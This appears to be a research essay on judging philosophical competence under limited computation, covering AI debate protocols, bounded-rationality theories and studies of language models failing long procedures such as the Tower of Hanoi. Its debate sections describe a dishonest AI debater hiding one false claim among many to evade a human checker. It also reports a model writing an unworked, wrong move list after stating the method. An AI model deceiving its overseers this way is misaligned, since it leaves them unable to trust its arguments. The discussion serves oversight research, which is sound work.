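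This could be very useful for the thousand philosophers. Once we had run the $3 \times 10^{29}$ operations, people could check the conclusion without reading ten million years of notes. It wouldn't help with the twenty-level tree, because Alice would have to write out all $10^{20}$ consultations.

If Alice doesn't have to write everything out, she can cheat in a way that Bob can't reliably expose. She could divide a false claim into a thousand smaller claims, one of which is false, without either of them knowing which. Bob may be sure that there is a mistake, but if he picks one claim at random to check, he has only a one in a thousand chance of finding it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

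In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) deal with this by changing Bob's task so that he only has to give each smaller claim a probability. Alice must then choose one claim and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If she doesn't know which claim is false, she can't reliably show that any of his probabilities is wrong. They prove that an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice, using not much more computation than she does.

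But an honest Alice can lose if her argument is fragile. Suppose a conclusion needs ten premises and Bob gives each a probability of 95%. The chance that all ten are true could be as low as 50%, and with twenty premises it could be zero. The theorem requires Alice to have a stable argument, one that small changes in the probabilities of the separate claims can't overturn. Many philosophical arguments are long chains that fail if one premise is false. Alice would do better with several separate considerations that each support her conclusion.

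Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, worked out how much such debates can save. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong, and Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one with a random pick. If she says that only 50 support it, a single mistake would overturn the claim, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules therefore let him win by showing how sensitive her argument is.

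If each claim depends on 99 others, ten levels down there are about $10^{20}$ claims. Bob has at least a one in four chance of following a mistake at each level, so he catches a false claim about once in $4^{10}$ debates, or once in a million. He would almost certainly catch it in a few million debates. With twenty levels, it would take about $10^{12}$. The number of debates needed still grows exponentially with the number of levels, but much more slowly than the number of claims. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's judgements without any information about how they form them.

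These protocols help people check an answer that an AI already has. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), early work assumed that the AI could already solve the problem, and research on overseeing powerful AI should instead focus on how the AI learns to solve it. If the AI can't find out what the tree would conclude, it has no correct answer to defend in the debate.

### Acting on an estimate of what an unrun procedure would conclude

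Even if nobody can run a procedure, an agent can act on its best estimate of what the procedure would output. Christiano expected an AI to use his definition of U this way, reasoning about U's likely value without having to calculate it. People can already be confident that 10,000 years of simulated philosophy wouldn't endorse torture for fun, without running the simulation. Christiano argued that an AI that could reason as well as we can would also know this, and so could have "well-founded beliefs about U".

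I think that this is the best reply to the claim that an infeasible procedure is useless.

 It makes the value of the procedure depend on how good the estimate is, and a good estimate needs several kinds of support.

The estimator needs evidence that connects the procedure to the world. A commenter under Christiano's post illustrated this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of some data from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. Suppose the definition of U contains only the hash of a person's brain scan, with an instruction to search through all possible scans for the one that matches. U is the same as before, and we can still say that it probably condemns torture, because we know that the scan came from a human. An AI that had only the definition couldn't work this out.

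Christiano argued that the AI could notice how well people predict one another, then copy their methods or simply ask them. The commenter doubted that an AI could ask useful questions when nobody can formally define "torture". Language models have weakened that doubt, since they have learned from human writing what people mean by the word. But that writing is evidence about people, which the commenter's example implies an AI would need.

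Estimating the result of long deliberation also requires a reason to think that it resembles the short deliberation we can observe. Many educated Europeans in 1700 accepted slavery, and a forecast of later moral opinion based on their considered views would have been badly wrong. If philosophers sometimes reverse their views after centuries, their views after a month are weak evidence of what they would think after 10,000 years.

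Finally, researchers have to check the estimates against real outputs. With enough computing, they could run many five-level trees and a few nine-level ones, and measure how often the small trees' answers predict those of the large ones. This would not directly test predictions about twenty levels, where new kinds of argument might appear.

Accuracy matters most when a decision is irreversible. Suppose an action is worth 10 if the procedure would approve of it and −100 if it wouldn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. An agent that is 95% confident of approval expects $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 100 = 4.5$ from acting and should act, but at 90% it expects −1 and should do nothing. An agent whose 95% estimates are right only 90% of the time would therefore act when it shouldn't.

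Another commenter worried that an AI pursuing U might use up the universe's resources trying to calculate it. An agent that weighs the benefit of a better estimate against the resources needed to compute it would stop much earlier, when further computing is unlikely to change its decision enough to justify using more.

Estimates of what long deliberation would conclude will tend to be most certain on questions like torture, where people already agree and have little need of the procedure. On a question such as how much insect suffering matters, an agent might be unable to do better than 50%. It could still choose actions it can reverse later, and spend its budget on the part of the deliberation most likely to change that estimate.

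## What competence means for a reasoner with limited resources

Nobody can run the twenty-level tree or score every combination of a hundred principles, yet some people are clearly better at philosophy than others. Philosophical competence therefore can't mean being able to run an ideal procedure. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, everyone accepts that reasoners with bodies have limited speed and memory, but philosophers disagree about how far this should shape theories of rationality.

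### Logical omniscience

Many formal theories of knowledge and belief assume logical omniscience, meaning that a person believes everything their beliefs entail. This is why ordinary probability theory requires certainty about a distant digit of $\pi$ before anyone has calculated it. In *Resource Rationality*, Icard (2023) repeats an example from the statistician I. J. Good, in which a rational person would have to bet any sum that the millionth digit is a 5 (counting the initial 3).

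No finite reasoner can be logically omniscient. Every belief has infinitely many consequences, and Church and Turing showed that no algorithm can always tell whether a statement is one of them. Logical omniscience would also leave philosophers with little to do. Gettier's counterexamples, for instance, showed without any new observation that a definition of knowledge conflicted with judgements people were already disposed to make. A logically omniscient reader would already have known about this conflict.

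We could instead expect people to believe only the consequences that are easy to reach, but how easy a consequence is to reach depends on the question. In an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, most people can quickly confirm that $43 \times 37 = 1591$ but can't quickly name the prime factors of 1591, although the same fact answers both questions. So we can't say whether someone knows the factors without specifying the question and the time allowed.

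### Standards that count the cost of thinking

Good and others have proposed standards that take into account the time and other resources that thinking uses. The table applies them to a chess player who has two minutes to choose a move. For comparison, it also includes a standard that ignores those resources, which Good called type I rationality.

| Standard | Proposed by | What the player has to do |
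|---|---|---|
| Type I rationality | Good | Play the move that unlimited analysis would recommend |
| Type II rationality | Good | Carry out whichever analysis gives the best result after subtracting the cost of the time it takes |
| Minimal rationality | Cherniak | Make some of the obviously useful inferences, such as noticing a threat to the queen |
| Bounded optimality | Russell and Subramanian | Follow the program that does best overall, out of all those the player's brain can run |
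| Resource rationality | Icard and others | Think in a way that scores well after subtracting its cost, which is a matter of degree |

Cherniak calculated that even an extremely fast computer couldn't check 138 beliefs for consistency, and he recommended "moderation in all things, including rationality". His standard for rationality is a minimum, so someone who meets it counts as a rational agent but may still be a very bad philosopher.

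Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, object to type II rationality that choosing the best analysis for a move can be harder than choosing the move. They ask instead which program a designer should install. Let $\mathcal{L}_M$ be the set of programs that a machine $M$ can run, and $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ the average score of program $l$ on that machine across the environments $\mathbf{E}$ it might face. The bounded-optimal program is

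$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

Their example is a computer with eight megabytes of memory that plays tournament chess against grandmasters. The memory can hold $2^{67{,}108{,}864}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them gets the best average results within the time limits, and that program is bounded optimal even if it often loses. A program that searched every line of play to the end would choose perfect moves, but it might take $10^{50}$ times too long.

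A bounded-optimal program is the best of those a machine can run, so it never requires more than the machine can do. But finding it can be too much for the designer, who can't test every candidate when their number has 20 million digits. A bounded-optimal method for philosophy would therefore always run within the machine's limits, but discovering it might still be hopeless.

Icard gives each program $\pi$ a value $V(\pi) = U(\pi) - C(\pi)$, where $U$ measures how well it does the task and $C$ is a penalty for the resources it uses. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) uses the same idea to explain human thought as the best use of limited computing resources. Almost any mistake looks rational if a theorist can decide afterwards how large the penalty for avoiding it would have been. Icard answers that researchers usually fix one conversion rate between a measurable resource,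 such as time, and the value of success, and apply it to every program they compare. This leaves them much less freedom to adjust the penalty.

### Two methods at different budgets

Suppose a philosopher has two methods for answering yes-or-no questions. Method A is right 99% of the time if it runs for a million steps, and Method B is right 80% of the time if it runs for a thousand. With fewer steps than it needs, either method can only guess.

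| Steps available for one question | A is right | B is right | More competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | 50% | 50% | Neither |
| 1,000 to 999,999 | 50% | 80% | B |
| 1,000,000 or more | 99% | 80% | A |

Which method is more competent depends on the budget. We could call A more competent without naming a budget if it did at least as well as B at every budget, but it doesn't. In the same way, who is better at chess can depend on whether a game lasts five minutes or five hours.

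The budget has to cover all the questions. If the philosopher has a thousand questions and a million steps in total, using B gets about 800 right. Using A, the philosopher has enough steps for only one question and has to guess the rest, which gets about 500 right. A does better than B only once the total reaches 613 million steps. With 500 million steps, the philosopher does best by using A on 499 questions and B on the other 501, which gets about 895 right, compared with 745 for A alone.

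The best method also depends on whether the philosopher knows the budget in advance. Russell and Subramanian prove that, with a known deadline, the best program is the single most accurate method that finishes in time. With an unknown deadline, it can be better to run several methods in order of increasing quality. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any point in the next two million steps, A alone is right 74.5% of the time and B alone 80%. Running B and then A gives the right answer 89.5% of the time, because if the deadline comes before A finishes, there is usually an answer from B to fall back on.

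The philosopher's confidence should also depend on the budget. Someone who knows method A but has only a thousand steps should use B and be 80% confident in the answer. Being 99% confident because a better method exists would be a mistake, and avoiding it takes no extra computing.

Real methods rarely have such sharp thresholds. Most improve gradually with more time, so fully comparing two of them would require a curve for each, showing its accuracy at every time limit.

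### Logics that limit the depth of reasoning

Logicians have also described limited reasoners by how many assumptions they can hold in mind at once. *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (Baldi and Hosni, 2022) illustrates this with a puzzle by Hector Levesque. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person?

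More than 80% of people get this wrong, usually by answering that it can't be determined. But Anne is either married or not. If she is, she is a married person looking at George, who is unmarried. If she isn't, Jack, who is married, is looking at an unmarried person. So the answer is yes.

A reasoner at depth 0 uses only the information given and what follows from it immediately, so it can't solve the puzzle. A reasoner at depth 1 can split the problem into two cases once, which is enough to solve it. At depth 2 it can split a case again, and so on. D'Agostino, Finger and Gabbay show in *Semantics and proof-theory of depth bounded Boolean logics* that reasoning is tractable at every fixed depth and approaches ordinary logic for "and", "or" and "not" as the depth increases.

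The computation required still grows quickly with depth. With a hundred simple statements, a straightforward search has 200 options at each level, since any one statement can be set to true or false. That makes 40,000 combinations at depth 2, eight million at depth 3 and about $10^{23}$ at depth 10.

A well-known argument against free will needs depth 1. If determinism is true, our actions were settled before we were born, so we aren't free. If it is false, our actions are partly random, so we still aren't free. Someone at depth 0 could accept both premises, have no view about determinism and never reach the conclusion.

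Depth-bounded reasoners fail differently from method B, in that they draw only valid conclusions but don't reach all of them. People who say the puzzle's answer can't be determined make a further mistake by treating the limits of their own reasoning as limits of the evidence. Philosophers may do the same when they call a question unanswerable.

Baldi and Hosni extend the idea to degrees of belief. In ordinary probability theory, someone who is 30% confident of a claim must be 70% confident that it is false. Under their rules, a limited reasoner's confidence in a claim and in its negation can add up to less than 100%. The gap shrinks as the reasoner works out more of the consequences of what it knows, and in the limit its degrees of belief follow the ordinary laws of probability.

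Arthaud and Rinard (2023), in *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic*, limit how many layers deep people can reason about one another's beliefs. They apply their logic to a classic puzzle in which children work out whether their own foreheads are muddy by noticing that the other children can't yet tell whether theirs are. They calculate bounds on how many layers deep the children must be able to reason to solve it.

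### The defence of ideal standards

In *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2021), the philosopher Jennifer Carr defends theories of perfect rationality against the complaint that no human can live up to them. She starts from how people use the word "ought". Suppose Kerry's library books are due at 6 p.m. Kerry ought to return them by then. But given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, and both rely on the same library rules. The only difference is which circumstances we take as given.

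On Carr's account, ideal and non-ideal standards of belief are related in the same way. The ideal ones ignore our mental limits and the non-ideal ones take some of them as given. So we can say that a philosopher ought to use method A and also that, taking as given a limit of a thousand steps, she ought to use B.

That explains how ideal standards can apply to people who can't meet them, but not why anyone should study them. The economist Amartya Sen argued against ideal theories of justice by pointing out that a hiker can compare two mountains without knowing which is the tallest in the world. Carr replies that standards for limited reasoners depend partly on convention. For example, we usually excuse people for forgetting things or calculating slowly, but we don't excuse confirmation bias. Everyone has both kinds of failing and can reduce them with effort, so it is hard to say why we treat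 them differently.

Carr also discusses an imaginary mathematician who infers Lagrange's theorem, that every whole number is the sum of four squares, from the basic axioms of arithmetic in one step. Most people would call this a lucky guess and the belief irrational, yet the inference can never lead from truth to falsehood. Carr suggests that we reject it because people need to share a small set of rules they can follow to trust one another's conclusions. Other sets would have served equally well. An ideal reasoner could use every valid rule, so it wouldn't have to choose a set.

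Stating the budget removes some of this arbitrariness. Judging philosophers by what they can do in an hour rather than a lifetime may be a convention, but B beats A at a thousand steps whichever budget we choose to judge by. Biases are harder to deal with, because before we can apply Russell and Subramanian's definition, we have to decide whether a person's confirmation bias is part of the machine, which we take as given, or part of the program, which we can criticise.

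Ideal standards can also mislead people who try to approximate them because, as Carr points out, the second-best option need not be the one that most resembles the best. For example, someone who follows method A for 999,999 steps comes very close to the ideal but does no better than a coin toss.

### The cost of deciding how to think

Suppose the philosopher has exactly a million steps and uses one of them to decide between A and B. That leaves 999,999, which is too few to run A. Deciding how to use the steps uses up some of them, and deciding how long to spend on that decision uses up more. Icard notes that many people, following Ryle, have concluded that a theory that accounts for the resources used in thinking must give up on finding the best option.

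Icard answers that $V(\pi)$ is a standard for judging a reasoner from outside. The reasoner doesn't have to calculate it, or even try to maximise it. A philosopher who uses B out of habit when time is short does well by this standard, and one who stops to think about it may do worse.

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by having the designer choose a program in advance. Like searching for a faster method, this is worth the effort only if the program will face enough similar decisions.

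They also give a way to handle an unknown deadline. The program runs the best method for a budget of one step, then the best for two steps, then four, eight and so on, until time runs out. If the deadline turns out to be $T$, the first budget that is at least $T$ is less than $2T$, and all the budgets up to and including that one add up to less than $4T$. So on a machine four times as fast, this program always does at least as well as one whose designer knew the deadline. With A and B, it would have B's answer within about 2,000 steps and A's within about 2.1 million.

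A reasoner can sometimes estimate whether more thought is worthwhile. Suppose a right answer is worth £100 and the philosopher already has an answer from B. Running A raises the chance of being right from 80% to 99%, which is worth £19 on average. Running A is therefore worthwhile if a million steps cost less than £19. This estimate takes almost no computing compared with running A, so there is little to gain from optimising it, and the regress can stop there.

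All these answers assume that somebody knows how accurate the methods are. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, a machine sorts letters by reading the postcodes, and its designers can measure each program's accuracy by counting the letters that go to the wrong place. Philosophers can rarely check their methods this way. This is a bigger obstacle than the regress, because someone who doesn't know whether A is right 99% or 60% of the time can't tell whether it is worth a million steps.

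### How much competence is enough

The best method a reasoner has the resources to run might not be good enough. However, in the comments under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, William_S suggested to Dai that it might not be very hard to solve philosophical problems well enough for "a pretty good future", even if an optimal future required answers very hard or impossible to get.

Dai granted that we might be lucky in this way. For example, Dai worries about whether we should try to influence universes bigger or richer than ours. If influencing them turns out to be impossible or not worthwhile, we lose nothing by never solving that problem. But Dai thought anyone trying to minimise existential risk, the risk of permanently ruining humanity's future, shouldn't rely on such luck.

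William_S then explained that a pretty good future could be one in which our descendants live happy lives, even if they miss out on much larger possibilities. He accepted Dai's argument as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, because a lot of value is at stake, but not as a reason to think that we are doomed without enormous progress. Dai replied that AI systems might corrupt people's values, deliberately or by accident, and saw more philosophical progress as one of the few ways to prevent this. Such corruption could threaten even William_S's modest future, since people might no longer want it.

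Another commenter used an example from physics to argue that partial understanding can be enough. Soviet physicists rejected quantum field theory for years because of an apparent inconsistency in its mathematics. Others carried on with it, and its account of electricity and magnetism became the most precise theory in physics, although the commenter says the inconsistency remains. But those physicists could tell from experiments that the theory was working.

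How much William_S and Dai disagree depends on how many philosophical questions we must get right to have a good future. Suppose there are ten important questions. If a good future needs only five right answers, method B succeeds more than 99% of the time. If it needs all ten, B succeeds only 11% of the time, against 90% for A. These figures assume that a method's mistakes are independent. If B's mistakes all came from one bad premise, so that it got either everything right or everything wrong, its chance of success would be 80% in both cases, and a "good enough" method would fail one time in five instead of less than one time in a hundred.

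## Language models that know a method and fail to carry it out

The philosopher with methods A and B never makes mistakes in carrying them out, so which method works depends only on the budget. But a language model can describe a procedure correctly, have enough computing power to finish it, and still make a mistake partway through.

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, gives a small example. Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When Zhang asked how to compare decimals, the same model gave the textbook method of lining up the decimal points and comparing digit by digit. It even worked through this very pair as an illustration and got it right. (Zhang's "competence" means applying a rule reliably, which is closer to what Chomsky called performance.)

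Zhang blames the way models represent numbers. "9.11" often appears in their training text as a date. Llama 2, an older model, completed "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", but "9.9 is a" with "number" and "decimal". Zhang argues that the architecture causes the failure and that larger models will share it. The evidence shows a gap between knowing a method and carrying it out, but it comes mainly from older models working without tools, so the gap may not be permanent.

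### The Tower of Hanoi experiments

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published the best-known study of this gap, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, on four puzzles whose size they could increase. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and $n$ disks stacked on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom and the smallest at the top. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

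The largest disk can't move to the third peg until all the others are on the second. So the player has to move $n-1$ disks out of the way, move the largest, and then move the $n-1$ disks again. If $M(n)$ is the smallest number of moves for $n$ disks, then

$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \qquad M(1) = 1,$$

which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and in general $2^n - 1$. Eight disks need 255 moves, and twenty need 1,048,575.

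Shojaee and colleagues gave each model 25 attempts at each size of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and counted an attempt as correct only if every move was legal and the stack ended up in the right place. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, but the models' accuracy fell towards zero from seven or eight disks. The researchers then put the recursive algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt. They expected following a method to take far less computing than finding one, but accuracy didn't improve, and the models failed at about the same size as before. The same thing happened with Checker Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two groups of checkers.

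The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the algorithm in that prompt tries each possible move in turn and backs up when it gets stuck. A model following it would still have to search for the solution, whereas the Tower of Hanoi algorithm involves no search.

### Which of the replies hold

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote, was the most widely shared reply. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, Lawsen later called it a joke full of errors, so its main points have to be judged on other evidence.

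Some of the puzzles did have no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat without any actor being near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat for three, this is impossible for six or more pairs, and Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had counted those cases as failures. They dropped the cases in a revised version, but replied that the models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable cases. The model had little trouble with a boat for two, the kind the Apple team had used for three pairs, and it reliably solved a case with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three. So the River Crossing results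 are weak evidence of a general limit on reasoning.

Lawsen also blamed limits on the length of the models' output. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), and each move takes about 10. A full solution takes about 41,000 tokens for twelve disks and 82,000 for thirteen, so the limit prevents a full solution only at thirteen disks or more. It can't explain a collapse at eight disks, which need about 2,550 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues also report that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came after only 40 or 50 moves.

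A better version of the objection is that the models didn't try to work out the moves. Lawrence Chan (2025), in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, reran the puzzle and found that with nine or more disks Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the solution was too long to work out by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then wrote a wrong list of moves without working it out. This may explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew, which Shojaee and colleagues had found puzzling. But it doesn't explain every failure. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still began to fail at around eight disks.

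Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and nearly all the answers were right. He ran too few trials for a precise figure, but Chan also reports that models can write such programs. Shojaee and colleagues reply that a teacher who asks students to do integrals by hand isn't interested in whether they can use software. That is fair if the aim is to test execution, but the programs are still good evidence that the models knew the method and so failed the original test because they couldn't carry it out.

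### How small errors add up

If each step of a procedure is right with probability $p$, and mistakes are independent, all $T$ steps are right with probability $p^T$. If $p$ is 99.9%, a thousand steps are all right about 37% of the time.

| Accuracy per move | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) | 20 disks (1,048,575 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 77% | 36% | Practically zero |
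| 99.99% | 97% | 90% | Practically zero |
| 99.9999% | 99.97% | 99.9% | 35% |

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and often fell by more than 50 percentage points beyond some size. They argue that a model following an algorithm should get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse suggests it relies on brittle rules of thumb. But compounding errors alone can produce a sudden collapse. A model with a steady 99% accuracy per move would solve the Tower of Hanoi 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven and under 1% with nine, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

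Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results don't fit a steady error rate per move, though. If "almost perfect" with five disks means 97%, its accuracy per move was about 99.9%, and it should have solved eight disks about 78% of the time, but it almost never did. Its accuracy per move must have been lower in larger puzzles, even though no single move is harder to work out.

The result is similar for arithmetic. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models two starting numbers and a list of simple instructions, such as "add the last two results". The models could not use a calculator or run code. Average accuracy fell from 63% for lists of five steps to 20% for lists of 95. Making steps depend on results from up to seven steps earlier lowered accuracy by a further 24 points. The models almost never recovered after giving a wrong answer. The average includes some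 very small models, but Kimi K2.5, which has over a trillion parameters, was among those whose accuracy dropped by more than 55 points.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't write out long reasoning. They split the job into 1,048,575 separate requests, each for one move. For each request, the model saw only the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy, and had to return the next move and the resulting position.

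The strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg along and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Anyone who can see the position and the last move can apply it. The recursive algorithm in the Apple study produces the same moves but takes much more memory to follow by hand, because the person has to keep track of which of up to $n$ nested subtasks they are in.

For each move, the system collected answers until one had $k$ more votes than any other. If each vote is right with probability $p$ and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

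$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

If each vote is 99.9% accurate, requiring a lead of two votes gives an error rate of about one in a million per move, and only a 35% chance of completing every move without an error. A lead of three cuts the error rate to about one in a billion and raises that chance to 99.9%. Even with 90% accuracy per vote, a lead of eight would give about a 98% chance. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the run contained no errors.

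The system also threw away any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. The error rate per vote was around one in a thousand for short answers but roughly one in ten for answers longer than about 700 tokens.

The cost grows in proportion to $s \ln s$ for a task of $s$ steps, because a longer task needs a slightly larger lead at every step. A million steps therefore cost about two thousand times as much as a thousand steps, rather than one thousand times. The cost stays this low only because the task is split so finely. At 99% accuracy per step, giving each request a thousand steps would raise the cost more than ten-thousandfold, since almost every vote would contain a mistake. Still, the system needed more than three million answers from a language model to do what a short program does in about a second. The experiment tested reliable execution, and nobody needed the solution.

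### When longer reasoning helps and when it hurts

Most providers now let users choose how much reasoning a model does before answering. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that more reasoning often helps, as it did for the philosopher who could run B and then A, but not always.

The clearest gain is in *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images. On the same 200 six-step questions, increasing the effort from low to high raised the score of one of OpenAI's Sol models from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered a Gemini model's score from 15.5% to 8.0%. The Sol model's score rose from 40% to 100% on questions about driven pendulums and fell from 70% to 50% on questions about stress in materials under load. Each topic had ten questions, so that fall is a difference of two questions and could be chance.

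More reasoning helps little when the model lacks the information it needs. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests whether models can find details in pictures. Spending nearly a hundred times as much on each question raised GPT-5.5's score from 2.4% to 10.6%, and spending 31 times as much on Claude Fable 5 made no measurable difference. The models extracted the wrong evidence from the images, and thinking longer about it didn't fix that.

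Longer reasoning can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Shojaee and colleagues saw this on easy puzzles, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found a correct solution early and then explored incorrect ones. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured the effect in six models by repeatedly asking them for an answer partway through their reasoning. Accuracy at the end was 5.6 to 13.4 points below its peak. Most of the later steps didn't change accuracy, and a growing share of those that did lowered it.

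*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compares effort settings task by task. Models often solve more tasks overall at higher effort, but on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, each of eight models failed some tasks at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest. A total score hides these losses. Standard arithmetic tests can hide them too. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that models stay accurate on such tests however long they reason, so new tasks were needed to find conditions in which accuracy falls.

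The eight-disk limit applied to models from the first half of 2025. Models from late 2026 carry out far longer tasks, though they still fail more often as the tasks get longer. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), GPT-6 Astra fully completed 37 of 77 long computer tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 32. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for simulated machines in which each stage triggers the next. On machines with 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth of what it scored on short ones, but its score dropped much less when it worked inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

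*Openhagen Worlds* (2026) shows one way models still fail at long tasks. It tests them on simulated scientific investigations. On investigations with eight stages, a leading model at very high effort completed 8 of 14, while a script that already had the method completed 13. GPT-6.1 Sol failed 32 trials with 12 to 20 stages. In 29 of them, it never filled the notebook it could have used to record its findings. In the other three, it filled the notebook only after the readings it needed had dropped out of its memory.

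### Where this matters for philosophy

If a method for philosophy were completely formal, like the one that scores every combination of a hundred principles, a language model would not need to work through it by hand. The model could write a program, and an ordinary computer could run it without slips. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes the general case for handing long calculations to tools. A model's slips matter for procedures whose steps need judgement, such as deciding whether one argument defeats another.

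Even there, unreliable execution need not add much computation. Take Christiano's tree with twenty levels below the top and about $10^{20}$ consultations, and suppose each answer is right 99.9% of the time. By the voting formula, requiring the winning answer to lead by eight votes would give a better than 95% chance that every consultation is correct. Voting would take about eight times as many consultations, a small factor beside the $10^{20}$ the tree already needs.

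Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step. Suppose a model gets a certain step wrong 60% of the time, always in the same way. With a single vote, the right answer wins 40% of the time. If voting continues until one answer leads by three, the right answer wins 23% of the time, and with a required lead of ten it wins under 2%, so extra votes make the mistake more likely. In the Tower of Hanoi, Meyerson and colleagues could check for such errors in advance, because they knew the correct move at every position. They ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 random steps and found none that it got wrong both times. Philosophers have no agreed answers to check against, so if they had a model vote on a disputed premise, they couldn't tell whether the winning answer was a repeated mistake.

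A move in the Tower of Hanoi also depends only on the current position, so the system could ignore everything that came before. A step in a philosophical argument might require keeping much of the argument in view. The same doubt applied to Hugh's tree, and Panda and colleagues found that models do worse when steps depend on earlier results. Votes on such steps would also be harder to count, because two philosophers can give the same answer in different words. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to decide which answers match. They distinguish executing a plan from having the insight to devise one, and leave open whether their method can handle insight. Some uncertainty may remain there however many votes the system collects.

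The studies of longer reasoning also relied on known answers, which let researchers mark each answer a model gave along the way and see when further reasoning made it less accurate. When a model changes its answer to a philosophical question after ten times as much reasoning, nobody can mark either answer, so it is unclear whether the extra reasoning corrected a mistake or introduced one.

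## Whether computing power is what limits AI in philosophy

Wei Dai thinks philosophy is computationally hard. If so, faster chips might speed up philosophical progress. But Dai also says that developers lack feedback, meaning a dependable way to tell good philosophy from bad, and faster chips don't provide it. Developers need this feedback before anyone uses a model, because they train it by rewarding good answers over bad ones.

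Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers to hard questions and 100 of them are right. A judge then accepts 90% of the right ones. The value of the accepted answers depends mostly on how often the judge also accepts wrong ones.

| Wrong answers the judge accepts | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
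| 10% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 30% | 90 | 2,970 | 3% |

Twice as much computing would double the number of answers but leave the last column unchanged. More judges would help if their mistakes were independent. If three such judges each accepted 10% of the wrong answers, 88% of the answers they all accepted would be right. But philosophers from one tradition tend to share blind spots, as do AI models trained on the same text. Extra judges may therefore help as little as extra votes did on a step that a model always gets wrong.

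### Dai's three-part model

Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* divides philosophical reasoning into proposing new ideas and arguments, evaluating existing ones, and updating a hidden state that changes how one proposes and evaluates in future. Dai thinks there is some chance that training a model only to evaluate, then having a computer search for the arguments it rates highest, would work out well. But without a deeper understanding of metaphilosophy, Dai doesn't see how anyone could be confident that leaving out the other two parts wouldn't lead to disaster, especially in the long run.

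Proposing philosophical ideas is hard to learn because there are few good examples. Gettier's paper on knowledge is three pages long, and philosophers seldom write anything like it, so a model trained on everything they publish would learn mostly from ordinary papers.

The hidden state is hard to learn because nobody can observe it. Suppose two philosophers read the same objection and both abandon the theory that only pleasure matters. One now distrusts all simple moral theories, while the other has given up only this one. They might publish identical papers this year and then disagree next year about a new simple theory. A model trained on this year's papers couldn't learn which of them to imitate. Dai adds that we can't tell whether an imitation would eventually reach the same answers as the original unless we already understand how philosophical reasoning works.

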